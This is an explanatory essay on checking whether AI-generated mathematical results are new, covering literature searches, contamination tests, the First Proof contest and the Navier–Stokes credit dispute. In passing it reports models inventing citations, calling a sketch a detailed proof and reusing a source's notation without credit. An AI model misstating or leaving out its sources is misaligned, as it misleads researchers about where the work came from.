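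Language models are good at this kind of translation, so it is worth asking one about the claim in a fresh conversation. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes researchers who had wondered for years about a question on error-correcting codes. GPT-5 proved a lower bound, and the researchers later found a construction showing that the bound was exact. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the full result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's argument was exactly the same as his. They asked GPT-5 Pro only after this, in a fresh conversation, whether it knew anything about the question, and it named Alon's paper and the theorem. Because they already knew of the paper, they could phrase the question to suit it, and the same request might have failed a month before, but the check is quick.

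The evaluator uses several phrasings to search journals, preprint servers, patents and the field's own databases. A company may describe a method in a patent and nowhere else. Theses, blogs, competition archives and old personal websites are also worth searching. The organisers of First Proof, the test built on unpublished solutions, checked their problems on language models before release. Scientific American reports that a partial proof of one problem still turned up soon afterwards, in an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, the mathematician who had set it.

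Someone then has to open every document the search returns, because models still get references wrong. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes asking GPT-5 Pro to back up one step of an argument. It first cited a paper that did not exist. When Gowers complained, it cited a real paper that appeared to contain exactly the result he wanted, but it gave the wrong authors. Feng and colleagues found that training Aletheia to use web search greatly reduced invented titles, but it could still credit a real 1976 paper with a "classical result" that the paper does not contain.

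The evaluator then asks specialists, and the wording of the request matters. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate how novel and feasible AI-written research ideas were. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) instead asked 13 experts to look for similarities between 50 documents written by language models and existing work. The experts judged that 12 of the documents (24%) either paraphrased an earlier work, with methods that matched step for step, or borrowed significantly from one. These documents did not acknowledge their sources, and built-in plagiarism detectors missed them. In separate experiments, automated detectors did badly at catching ideas that a model had deliberately copied.

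The models in that study are long out of date, so the 24% is weak evidence about current ones. It could be too low even for the models studied, because experts can only match a document to a source they know or can find. It could also be too high, since people asked to look for borrowing may be quicker to see it. But an editor learns more from a reviewer who has to name a source, or say they found none, than from one who scores novelty from one to ten.

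Finally, the evaluator names the closest earlier document for each claim and says what it lacks. For problem 728, Tao pointed to an earlier paper by the number theorist Carl Pomerance, who then wrote a short note showing that the paper's methods also solve the problem. The AI's proof was still the first to address the problem explicitly, partly because the original wording had allowed unwanted trivial solutions. Naming Pomerance's paper is far more informative than just calling the solution new, because a reader can open the paper and decide how large the remaining step was. If the search turns up nothing close, the evaluator should at least record where it looked, with which terms and on what date.

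### Google DeepMind's audit of 700 problems

The team behind Aletheia published the fullest account of such a search. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, they ran Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open in Bloom's database, and they reported both failures and successes.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own verifier passed as potentially correct | 212 |
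| Answers that people could definitely grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 |

Twelve answers were too ambiguous to grade, sometimes because the question itself was open-ended. Of the remaining 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid answers to a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, and these were often trivial. Most of the misreadings came from notation and definitions. Nobody had given Aletheia the conventions that Bloom's site uses, so it confused technical terms that have more than one accepted meaning.

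Feng and colleagues sorted the 13 meaningful answers into four classes. By their March 2026 paper the classes stood as follows:

- *Autonomous resolution*: Aletheia found the first known solution to the whole problem (652 and 1051).
- *Partial solution*: it found the first known solution to one part of a problem (654 and 1040).
- *Independent rediscovery*: it worked out a correct solution, and people later found one in the literature (397, 659, 935 and 1089).
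- *Literature identification*: it found that the literature already contained an explicit solution (333, 591, 705, 992 and 1105).

Four of the 13 were new in whole or in part, and nine were not. News reports tend to merge the last two classes. Quanta Magazine, for example, credits the team with four solutions and with finding nine old ones. The count is right, but for four of the nine, people, not Aletheia, found the old solution, after Aletheia had written its own. A literature search cannot settle whether those four were independent, because that depends on what the model had absorbed in training.

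The nine earlier answers were in very different places:

| Problem | Class | Where the earlier answer was |
|---|---|---|
| 397 | Rediscovery | A 2012 selection test for China's school olympiad team |
| 659 | Rediscovery | A 2014 blog post, which left out one case |
| 935 | Rediscovery | An argument that specialists already knew well |
| 1089 | Rediscovery | A remark in a 1981 paper |
| 333 | Literature find | A 1977 paper that Erdős co-wrote |
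| 591 | Literature find | A 2010 paper, after an earlier solution that stayed unpublished |
| 705 | Literature find | A 1999 thesis |
| 992 | Literature find | A 1994 journal paper |
| 1105 | Literature find | A 2005 paper and an unpublished manuscript |

A search limited to journal articles would have missed several of these. Bloom's page for problem 1105 already mentioned the unpublished manuscript, but the problem still counted as open.

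The human experts' longest and hardest step was checking whether the answers were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. At one point the team counted nine new solutions. That number had fallen to five by the January paper, partly because the team had sent the solutions privately to outside experts, and to four by March, when problem 935 was reclassified as a rediscovery. Feng and colleagues attribute the losses before January to what they found in untangling the literature rather than to mathematical errors, so a Lean proof of all nine would not have prevented those losses.

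*From Solvers to Research* explains why dividing 13 by 700 does not give a success rate. The 13 include solutions that the system looked up as well as ones that it worked out. The 700 are problems that were labeled open, but nobody had checked each one to confirm that it was.

### Claims that fell after the announcement

The DeepMind team did most of its checking before it published. Others announced their results before checking, and by March 2026 at least four AI solutions to Erdős problems (281, 333, 397 and 1026) had turned out to overlap with earlier work.

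Early on Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof resolving Problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He described it as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved fully autonomously and that no person had solved before. Within a few hours, another user pointed to the 1977 paper, which Aletheia had found earlier that month. Erdős had written it with Donald Newman before he posed the problem. Their theorem concerns finite sets, and a standard method extends it to the infinite sets in the question, so even Erdős may not have noticed that he had the answer. Quanta Magazine quotes Barreto, who said he had "fallen for this twice now", asking other users to put more effort into searching the literature.

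Problem 397 is to determine whether a certain equation between products of binomial coefficients has only finitely many solutions. Aletheia found a simple formula that generates infinitely many. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, an AI system from the start-up Harmonic, later found the same formula. Then someone noticed that it was essentially the answer to Problem 3 of the 2012 Chinese test, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also records. The test problem was in an archive of school competitions, where someone looking for research on Erdős's question would not naturally have searched.

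Neel Somani obtained a proof of Problem 281 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and The Decoder quotes Tao calling it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open mathematical problem. It then emerged that a little-known theorem by Rogers immediately reduces the problem to a result that Davenport and Erdős had proved in 1936. Together the two results leave almost nothing to prove, but neither answers the question alone, so the answer would still have been new under patent law's single-document test. Both Tao and Feng et al. point out that the AI's proof takes a different approach from the older one, so the proof may be new even though the answer is not.

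Feng and colleagues say that human mathematicians very rarely duplicate earlier work in this way. Their explanation is that many of these solutions are so simple that nobody would have paid attention to them if a person had found them. A mathematician who solved an obscure Erdős problem in passing might have left the solution as a remark or not written it down at all. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people also found the remaining "new" solutions years ago and never published them. A solution that nobody else could have read isn't prior art, but it weakens any claim that the machine found something people had not.

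Counts of AI successes need the same caution. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted papers on open problems, presents its list as evidence of what people have claimed, not as a definitive count of problems solved.

### How much a clean search is worth

If a search finds no earlier work, the probability that the result is new depends on how often the search misses earlier work and on what share of the claims were old to begin with.

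Take a batch of correct results in which N are new and K are already known. Suppose the search misses a fraction m of the known ones and never mistakes a new result for an old one. All N new results survive the search, along with m × K old ones, so the chance that a surviving claim is new is

N / (N + mK).

The audit found 4 new results (N) and 9 known ones (K), so before any search, the chance that one of these results is new is 4/13, or about 31%. If a search misses 10% of known results and finds no match for this one, the chance rises to 4/(4 + 0.9), or about 82%. If it misses 30%, the chance rises only to 4/(4 + 2.7), or about 60%. These miss rates are illustrative, and the true rate could be higher or lower.

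The audit's own history suggests that 30% is not pessimistic. Of the nine solutions the team once counted as new, at most four (44%) still are. Some of the others may have been dropped because of a faulty problem statement, so this is only a rough guide to how early checks perform.

A second search helps if it misses different results from the first. Two independent searches that each miss 30% of known results would together miss only 9%, and the chance that a surviving claim is new would rise from 60% to about 83%. In practice, searches miss some of the same results. Two people who type the same words into the same database will both miss the 1981 remark. Asking a specialist from another field, or searching under another field's terms, comes closer to an independent search than repeating the first one more carefully.

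The share of new results among the claims being checked matters as much as the quality of the search. If a batch contains nine new results and four known ones, and the search misses 10% of the known ones, a claim for which it finds no earlier version has a 96% chance of being new. Obscure problems call for the most suspicion, because an old solution could easily have gone unnoticed. An earlier correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis could hardly have escaped attention, so an evaluator can spend very little time looking for one and should search instead for earlier versions of the proof's methods, where a forgotten precedent is much more likely.

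## Checking whether the model had already seen the answer

People found earlier solutions to four of the Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered, which left Google DeepMind's team unsure whether the agent had worked out its answers or remembered them. *Contamination* means the answer, or a decisive hint, reached the model through its training data, search tools or prompts. Evaluators have to check for it separately from prior art, because a model can solve an old problem without having seen the solution, and an unpublished hint can help it solve a new one.

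An answer can reach a model by five main routes:

- *Verbatim training text*: the training data contains the published solution itself.
- *A paraphrase or intermediate source*: the model never read the original, but it read lecture notes, a forum thread or a later paper that uses the idea.
- *Live search*: the model finds the solution on the web while it works.
- *A hint in the prompt*: the wording of the question gives away part of the answer. "Prove that the limit is √3" tells a solver much more than "find the limit".
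- *Users' unpublished work*: researchers describe unfinished work to a chatbot, and the developer trains a later model on the conversations.

No single test covers all five.

| Test | Routes it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning log | Live search, hints in the prompt | Recall from training, which may leave no trace |
| Searching the training text | Verbatim text | Paraphrases, and any text the developer keeps private |
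| Posing problems after the cutoff | Training text of every kind | An older answer to the new question |
| Removing search tools | Live search | Everything the model learned in training |
| Deleting the knowledge and asking again | Verbatim text and paraphrases | Knowledge that the deletion only hid |
| Training only on old text | All training text from after the chosen date | Misdated documents, and hints in the question |

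### Logs and training text

A reasoning log is the text a model produces while it works on a problem, before its final answer. Feng and colleagues scanned Aletheia's logs from the four rediscoveries and concluded that the agent had not taken its solutions directly from the published ones. This is good evidence that the agent did not look up the solutions while working, because a search leaves a query and a retrieved page in the log. It is much weaker evidence that the agent did not remember them, since a model can reproduce an argument from its training data without any step that looks like recall.

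Outsiders often can't run even this check. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that OpenAI provided prompts for only ten of the results in its October release. For each of those ten, OpenAI also provided a summary of the model's attempts. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces". A summary may leave out the step where the model drew on an earlier paper.

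Searching the training text is more direct, but few developers publish theirs. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models, and its OLMoTrace tool finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and that text. A long match is strong evidence that the model had seen the passage in training. Finding no match rules out only verbatim copying, because the tool would miss the same proof in other words or another language. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models produced most of 2026's best-known results, keep their training text private.

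### New problems and no search

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes RealMath, a benchmark that guards against memorised answers by collecting questions from papers posted after the tested models' training cutoff. This method needs reliable dates. Feng and colleagues were careful about dates when they reported that Gemini Deep Think, the model behind Aletheia, had solved one problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad completely and another with a minor mistake. The model's cutoff fell between the 2024 and 2025 contests, so it might have seen the 2024 solutions. The researchers did not describe the 2025 problems as strictly unseen either, because those had been public for six months.

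Keeping the problems private also helps, as long as the developer has no access to them. FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred unpublished problems, only partly meets this condition, because OpenAI, which funded it, has some of the problems and solutions.

Removing a model's search tools prevents it from searching for the answer during the test, and comparing its results with and without them shows how much it depends on search. Disconnecting the tools is safer than instructing the model not to use them. Models without search also produce more fabricated citations, so their answers are unreliable for identifying the earlier work behind them.

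### First Proof's first batch

First Proof avoids the dating problem by using questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not published. Biologists had tried something similar in 2025, when they asked Google's AI co-scientist about an unpublished finding on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

Eleven mathematicians released ten questions on 5 February 2026. Each came from its author's own research and had a proof of about five pages or less, which the organisers posted in encrypted form. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system, with web search allowed, until the end of 13 February. Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, reports that the organisers deliberately kept the window short. Lauren Williams, one of the eleven, had needed longer than that to solve her own problem with a co-author, so people were unlikely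 to finish in time without AI.

The organisers risked exposing the questions to AI developers while choosing them, because they tried about 20 on commercial models, partly to find out whether any had a known answer. They turned off the setting that lets developers train on conversations, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30 days.

Earlier work related to some of the questions turned up anyway. GPT-5.2 Pro answered the first question by quoting the forgotten sketch on Martin Hairer's website, which it wrongly described as a detailed proof. The ninth question was a variant of a theorem that Joe Kileel, who wrote the question, had published with colleagues in 2024. The best answer came from a run in which the prompt told the model not to search, so live search is an unlikely explanation. The model could still have learned the 2024 theorem in training, although its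 proof differed from Kileel's.

The tenth question asked for a faster way to solve a large system of equations. Tammy Kolda, who wrote it, thought the best AI answer was better than her own because it needed less computation and contained an insight she had missed. She then searched for a few technical terms and found the main idea in a 2016 paper. When she wrote the question, she had not known that much of the answer was already public.

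The organisers' own tests gave public models one attempt at each prompt, and only the answers to questions 9 and 10 were correct. Two company systems did better. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports six solutions that a majority of experts rated correct. The team ran Aletheia twice, with different underlying models, and took the better answer to each problem. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five solutions that the company thought had a high chance of being correct, after it withdrew a sixth. In the table, the Aletheia column gives the number of experts who rated the answer correct, and the last column gives OpenAI's own assessment.

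| Problem | Closest earlier material the organisers described | Aletheia | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sketch of a proof on the author's website | No answer | Not on its list |
| 2 | A solution to an easier version | 4 of 4 | Withdrawn |
| 3 | A solution to a related problem | No answer | Not on its list |
| 4 | None described | No answer | Likely correct |
| 5 | A paper whose outline the proof could follow | 4 of 4 | Likely correct |
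| 6 | None described | No answer | Likely correct |
| 7 | None described | 3 of 3 | Not on its list |
| 8 | None described | 5 of 7 | Not on its list |
| 9 | A 2024 theorem about a similar case | 4 of 4 | Likely correct |
| 10 | A 2016 paper containing the main idea | 2 of 2 | Likely correct |

The only problems that both systems apparently solved were 5, 9 and 10, and all three had a close published precedent. Ten problems are too few to support a strong conclusion, and each system also solved problems for which the organisers described no precedent. Neither system solved problem 1, even though earlier material on it existed.

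The scores need some caution. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts. A suggested strategy is a hint in the prompt, even if from one of the model's own earlier attempts. The organisers did not grade the first batch formally. For *RMA* (2026), at least three expert mathematicians per problem later graded solutions without knowing which system had written them. Originality is harder to grade than correctness. "Nothing in math is totally without precedent," the mathematician Daniel Litt told Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

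### The later rounds

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes much tighter controls for the second batch. Contributors could discuss their problems with an AI system only through a service that kept no data. The organisers dropped two problems after preliminary tests, in which a model immediately reduced one to a published result and a model's search found a reference from which the other followed quickly. The organisers then ran four systems themselves, with one attempt per problem and no human input. About 30 referees graded the anonymous solutions.

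For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution, counting those that needed only minor revisions. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best system got six or seven basically right. Nature said the June results came from the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

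Training data can include an argument close to a problem's solution even if it doesn't include the problem. Richard Schwartz had proved that a smooth paper Möbius band, made by twisting a strip and joining its ends, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For problem 2, he asked for a similar result about bands made of triangles that the solver may stretch and squeeze. He designed the question so that a system could not simply cite his theorem, but would have to find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate the argument. Three of the four systems translated his argument. The question also contained the number √3, a clue that his paper was relevant.

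First Proof (2026) published the third batch's results on 14 October. The human proofs were now up to 12 pages long, and the organisers deducted points for wrong answers to give systems a reason to leave a problem blank. ProofCouncil, a program that calls several models repeatedly and checks their work, solved nine of the ten problems. Its main model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved seven with one query per problem. At least one system solved each problem, but none solved all ten. The only entrant built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, made major errors in every solution. The organisers plan a fourth batch for January 2027, and they need new problems each time because models can learn the old solutions once they are public.

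### Subconscious plagiarism

Feng and colleagues use the term *subconscious plagiarism* for a model reproducing knowledge from its training without attribution. They don't mean that the model has a subconscious. The idea comes from human cases, such as a 1976 case in which a US court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the tune of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". The earlier song had been a hit, so he had almost certainly heard it. An evaluator can compare two proofs as the court compared two songs, but often can't establish what the model has read.

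Shared names are better evidence of copying than a shared strategy, because two people who solve the same problem may need the same lemma but have much less reason to choose the same names. Two of the solutions to Schwartz's problem reused his labels B, T, D and H without citing his paper, and one also used his terms "T-patterns" and "bends". A third cited the paper, but only as background to a different part of the argument. The referees still passed all three because the mathematics was correct, although they noted that a journal would probably have rejected one immediately if a person had submitted it.

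The evidence on problem 1 was weaker. Referees thought it reasonably likely that two systems had drawn on work by the logician Turetsky, partly because the question shared key words with the title of one of Turetsky's papers. But a missing citation alone does not show that a system copied the work, since the model may never have been exposed to the paper.

Other solutions looked more original. On problem 3, ProofCouncil proved a family of cases that the referees considered new. It had evidently not followed the human proof, because it missed the connection to a well-known conjecture on which that proof depended. On problem 5, one system found an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. A different argument may still come from another source, but the experts in the field did not recognise one here.

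In the third batch, referees scored attribution separately. They judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. Because ProofCouncil uses Astra, the gap suggests that extra checking can recover some sources a single query leaves out.

### Deleting the knowledge and asking again

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, suggests a way to test models on problems whose solutions are already public. *Unlearning* means altering a trained model so that it loses something it knows, usually to protect privacy or copyright. An *ablation* removes one part of a system to see what stops working. Yang's test has four steps:

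1. Choose a known result T, such as a theorem or an algorithm.
2. List its *forget-closure*, F(T). This includes every statement and proof of T, paraphrases of them, the lemmas that lead to it, and any chain of reasoning from which the model could reconstruct it.
3. Make the model unlearn all of F(T). Then look for traces by asking rephrased questions, examining the model's internal activity and checking whether a little retraining brings the knowledge back.
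4. Give the model only permitted axioms and tools, and ask it to derive T. A proof checker such as Lean, or a hidden set of software tests, decides whether it has succeeded.

One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which finds a word in a long text without going back over characters it has already read. After losing the algorithm and every explanation of it, the model would have to invent an efficient search method.

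Yang's paper is a proposal with no experiment, and later research on unlearning is not encouraging. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal representations layer by layer before and after unlearning. They barely changed in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged only near the output. The procedure had mostly changed what the model produced and left the knowledge largely intact. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers recovered supposedly deleted knowledge by changing only the prompt to emphasise certain key words. After such unlearning, a model might appear to rediscover a theorem that it had in fact retained.

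Yang expects the test to become stricter as unlearning improves, but better methods would not determine where the forget-closure should end. The model's success is weak evidence if the evaluator leaves in a lemma that gives the theorem away. Deleting too much could make the model fail because it no longer knows enough mathematics. Yang would check that the model still performs well on unrelated subjects, but the damage is more likely to be in closely related ones.

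The test also requires access to the model's weights, so only the developer can run it on a closed model. Even if the altered model derives the theorem, the original may have recalled it from memory.

### Models that know only the past

Training a model only on old text avoids having to delete anything. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a system that learned only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

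The date is a good choice because by 1911 physicists had special relativity, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's laws predicted, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein had already argued that gravity bends light, but he did not complete general relativity, in which matter and energy curve space and time, until November 1915. A machine that developed the theory from what was known in 1911 would have produced a new category without having read the answer.

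Several groups have built date-limited language models, though none of these projects amounts to Hassabis's test. In 2025 a group of economists trained a series of models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, on text that stopped at successive years from 1999 onwards. They wanted to know whether language models predict share prices well only because their training text covers what happened next, and found that this had a modest effect. Later that year, researchers in Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training text ends in 1913, 1929 or a later year. In April 2026 another group released talkie, trained on English text published before 1931. Its developers reported that an earlier version still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933.

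Such leaks are hard to prevent, because scanned books can carry wrong dates, modern introductions and later notes. The people who run the test know general relativity, so they can also leak the answer through their choice of question. A prompt that mentions Mercury's orbit and curved geometry together gives the model one of the hardest connections. BACON, the 1980s program that rediscovered scientific laws, had similar help. King describes how it looked for constant ratios and products among measured quantities, but people had chosen which quantities to measure.

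Hindsight can distort the grading too. If a model writes ten thousand speculative theories of gravity, a physicist who knows the right one can pick out whichever looks closest. The evaluators should therefore fix the prompt, the number of attempts and the standard for success before they start.

Failure would be hard to interpret, because a model trained only on text from before 1911 may be too weak at physics and mathematics to have a fair chance. Far less text survives from that period than a modern model normally learns from. Success under strict conditions would be very strong evidence that a machine can produce a new category, and I expect even sceptics would accept it.

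### Credit and capability

None of these tests can prove that a model had no source for its answer. Developers keep most training data private, ideas can reach a model through intermediate texts, and a search of the public record would miss a user's unpublished draft. An evaluator should therefore say which possible sources the tests ruled out and which they did not. "Web search was off and the problem was newer than the stated cutoff, but we could not inspect the training data" is more useful than "the model had not seen the answer".

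Contamination matters even when a result has never been public before. If a proof grew out of a user's unpublished notes, it is poor evidence of what the model could do without them. The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is partly about whether a mathematician's prompts to the company's coding tool could have influenced its model, which OpenAI denies.

First Proof's problem 7 shows the reverse. Shmuel Weinberger had described it as open in a 2023 book and then solved it with two colleagues, but they did not publish their proof until the February contest closed. In the meantime, Aletheia found a different proof, which Feng and colleagues say they would have considered worth publishing as research if the human solution had not existed. The mathematicians solved the problem first and deserve the credit. But because their solution was not public, Aletheia's proof is much better evidence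 of ability than it would be if a solution had been in print for decades.

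## Separating the AI's contribution from people's

Even when a result is new to both the world and the model, its main idea may have come from a person. Someone may have suggested the method, split the problem into easier parts, or picked the one promising draft out of fifty. The number of pages the AI wrote doesn't measure its autonomy, because one remark from a mathematician can contribute more than a hundred pages of routine algebra. An evaluator has to identify the idea without which the result would have failed and find out where it came from.

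### Three levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues rate significance from 0 to 4 and grade autonomy separately with one of three letters: H for primarily human work, C for collaboration and A for essentially autonomous work.

At level H, people supply the core mathematics and the AI's part is minor, such as a literature search or a routine proof the authors could have written themselves. One example is a paper on Markov decision processes, models of step-by-step decisions with partly random outcomes. Five computer scientists needed a fact about numbers to finish their proof. The number theorist Carlo Pagano supplied it, and Aletheia then found a stronger version, which went into the paper. The grade is debatable because Aletheia's bound was better than any found by the people and other models that tried, so it isn't obvious that the authors could have found it. They could have finished the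 proof without it, though, because Pagano's version was enough.

Level C requires essential contributions from both people and the AI. Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo studied independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no two directly connected. Aletheia outlined a proof and supplied its crucial ideas. Lee and Seo worked out the details, sometimes keeping only Aletheia's statement of a step and proving it their own way. This reverses the usual division of labour, in which a person plans and a machine fills in the details.

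At level A, the AI produces all the core mathematics, while people pose the question and write up the answer. The example is a paper on eigenweights, constants in a formula that links geometry to number theory. Three mathematicians had calculated some of them but had no general method. Aletheia found one using techniques from algebraic combinatorics unfamiliar to all three. Tony Feng, one of the three, is the paper's sole author and a leader of the Aletheia project, so the A grade comes from the system's own developer.

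The scale gives less weight to an AI's hints than to a person's. If talking to an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea but the AI never states it, the work gets an H, even if the research would not have happened without the conversation. An essential hint from a person, however, rules out an A. This makes the scale conservative about crediting AI, which is sensible because AI companies gain from exaggerating its contribution. Feng and colleagues add that mathematicians can also win publicity by overstating how much AI contributed to their own papers.

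### The eigenweights card

A *human–AI interaction card* is a short table that lists, in order, what people asked and what the AI answered. The card for the eigenweights paper has three exchanges. In the first, a person asked Aletheia to calculate the eigenweights for groups of type A, one of several standard families of symmetries. Aletheia returned a fully correct solution, and the card lists the four tools it used, including the Murnaghan–Nakayama rule from combinatorics. The person then asked about type C and later type D, and Aletheia solved both with variants of the same tools. The card ends with a link to the raw prompts and outputs.

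The card shows that nobody suggested a method between the questions, but it leaves out how the project began. The team had earlier put one family of eigenweights, whose values they already knew, into an internal benchmark. No model could solve it at first, but one eventually did, and the mathematicians preferred its proof to their own. They therefore had good reason to think AI could handle the general case before they wrote the card's first prompt. Choosing a problem that suits the tool is a human contribution that is easy to miss.

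Cards are more useful when people and AI take turns contributing to a project. Aletheia solved Erdős problem 1051, and people then proved a more general version. Gemini Deep Think proposed a further generalisation but gave only a rough argument for it. People weakened one of the assumptions and proved the result. A press release could accurately call this a theorem that AI helped to generalise without mentioning that people wrote the final proof.

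### Checking the account

King calls for complete provenance, meaning a record of where each part of a discovery came from. For each result, the record should show who chose the problem, who supplied the key hypothesis, who repaired the failures and who interpreted the result. Often no single person or system did all four. King notes that people usually give a predictive model its problem, its training data and its measure of success, so they may have done most of the science even when the prediction is brilliant.

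The people who keep the record may forget a hint or leave one out, so checks that don't rely on their memory are useful. One is to rerun the original prompt several times without hints, each time in a fresh session. If the system still succeeds, it didn't need the hints. If it fails, the hints may have been essential, or the original success may have been lucky. Long conversations are hard to repeat, and Feng and colleagues could not exactly replicate the one behind the generalised problem 1051.

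Another check is to give the same prompts to a weaker system, since a prompt that reveals the answer should help that system too. Feng and colleagues did this with an older version of Deep Think, running on the same underlying model as Aletheia. This version of Deep Think failed on all three eigenweight prompts and on the harder of Lee and Seo's two, which is some evidence that those prompts revealed little of the answers.

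The older system also solved eight of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered meaningfully. It solved seven of the eight that Aletheia had solved itself, but only one of the five for which Aletheia had found a published solution. In this small sample, Aletheia's advantage seems to have been mostly in finding papers.

Researchers should also publish their prompts and failures, and say how many problems they tried. A system with a 1% chance of solving any given problem has about a 95% chance of solving at least one in 300. If researchers report only the success, readers will think the system is far more reliable than it is. The papers on eigenweights, independent sets and decision processes came from a larger benchmarking effort, in which the AI made no progress by itself on most problems.

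### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 an argument over who had supplied an idea became front-page news. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. Solving A or B means proving that smooth flows stay smooth. Solving C or D means proving that a flow can break down, and the solver may push the fluid with an outside force as long as the force is also smooth.

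Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had introduced the approach of using an outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the method to Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation. Most specialists were using computer simulations with strict control of the errors, while Martínez-Zoroa worked without a computer. By 2023 the two had produced a blowup in a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids with no viscosity, but the blowup required a badly behaved force.

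Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the strategy with an abstract equation, N(u) = f. Here u is the flow, N stands for the law of motion and f is the outside force. Suppose a smooth flow u_lo needs a force f_lo. Add a finer ripple, u_hi, at the cost of some extra force:

N(u_lo + u_hi) = f_lo + f_hi

The ripple should be large and the extra force tiny, so the ripple has to satisfy

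N(u_lo + u_hi) − N(u_lo) ≈ 0.

This is possible because the existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, as Tao put it in a shorter post. The enlarged flow then amplifies a still finer ripple, and so on, and in the limit the flow blows up.

Infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. A ripple of height *a* and frequency λ has a *k*th derivative of size roughly *a*λ^*k*, so the total force is smooth only if the heights of the successive forces shrink faster than any power of their frequencies grows. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not achieved this. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic did so for the Euler equations, with a great deal of help from Claude and from OpenAI's coding tool Codex. They had a Lean-verified proof by 22 August and began rewriting it so that people could read it.

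OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened next. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups of agents and versions C and D to others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve an easier problem, finding a blowup in the Euler equations with no outside force.

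The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution into their prompts. They used Codex to pass each group's most useful findings to the others. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the launch, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had found a blowup with a smooth force, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the millions of dollars.

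Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results late on 7 September, earlier than they wanted, and OpenAI announced its proof the next day. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had heard of their progress and then adopted their method. Buckmaster also said that he and Alpöge had been putting all their drafts into Codex, and that he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. But he added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

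Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that the company had prompted its models with the pair's prompts or proofs. OpenAI changed its position on training. Its announcement said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that the company could not rule it out. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a much firmer statement from the following evening, which said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, reports that OpenAI later added this to its own account.

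Those two months include August, when the pair made their breakthrough, so the denial covers the most important drafts. As quoted, it doesn't cover earlier prompts or any that Alpöge entered. It also comes from an interested party, and outsiders cannot inspect the data to check it.

Buckmaster thought the choice of a forced blowup was suspicious because almost nobody else was working on one. I think this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Versions C and D explicitly include the force, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public, so a system with a copy of the internet could have found the approach without seeing private drafts. The same papers could also explain why, as Scientific American reports, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

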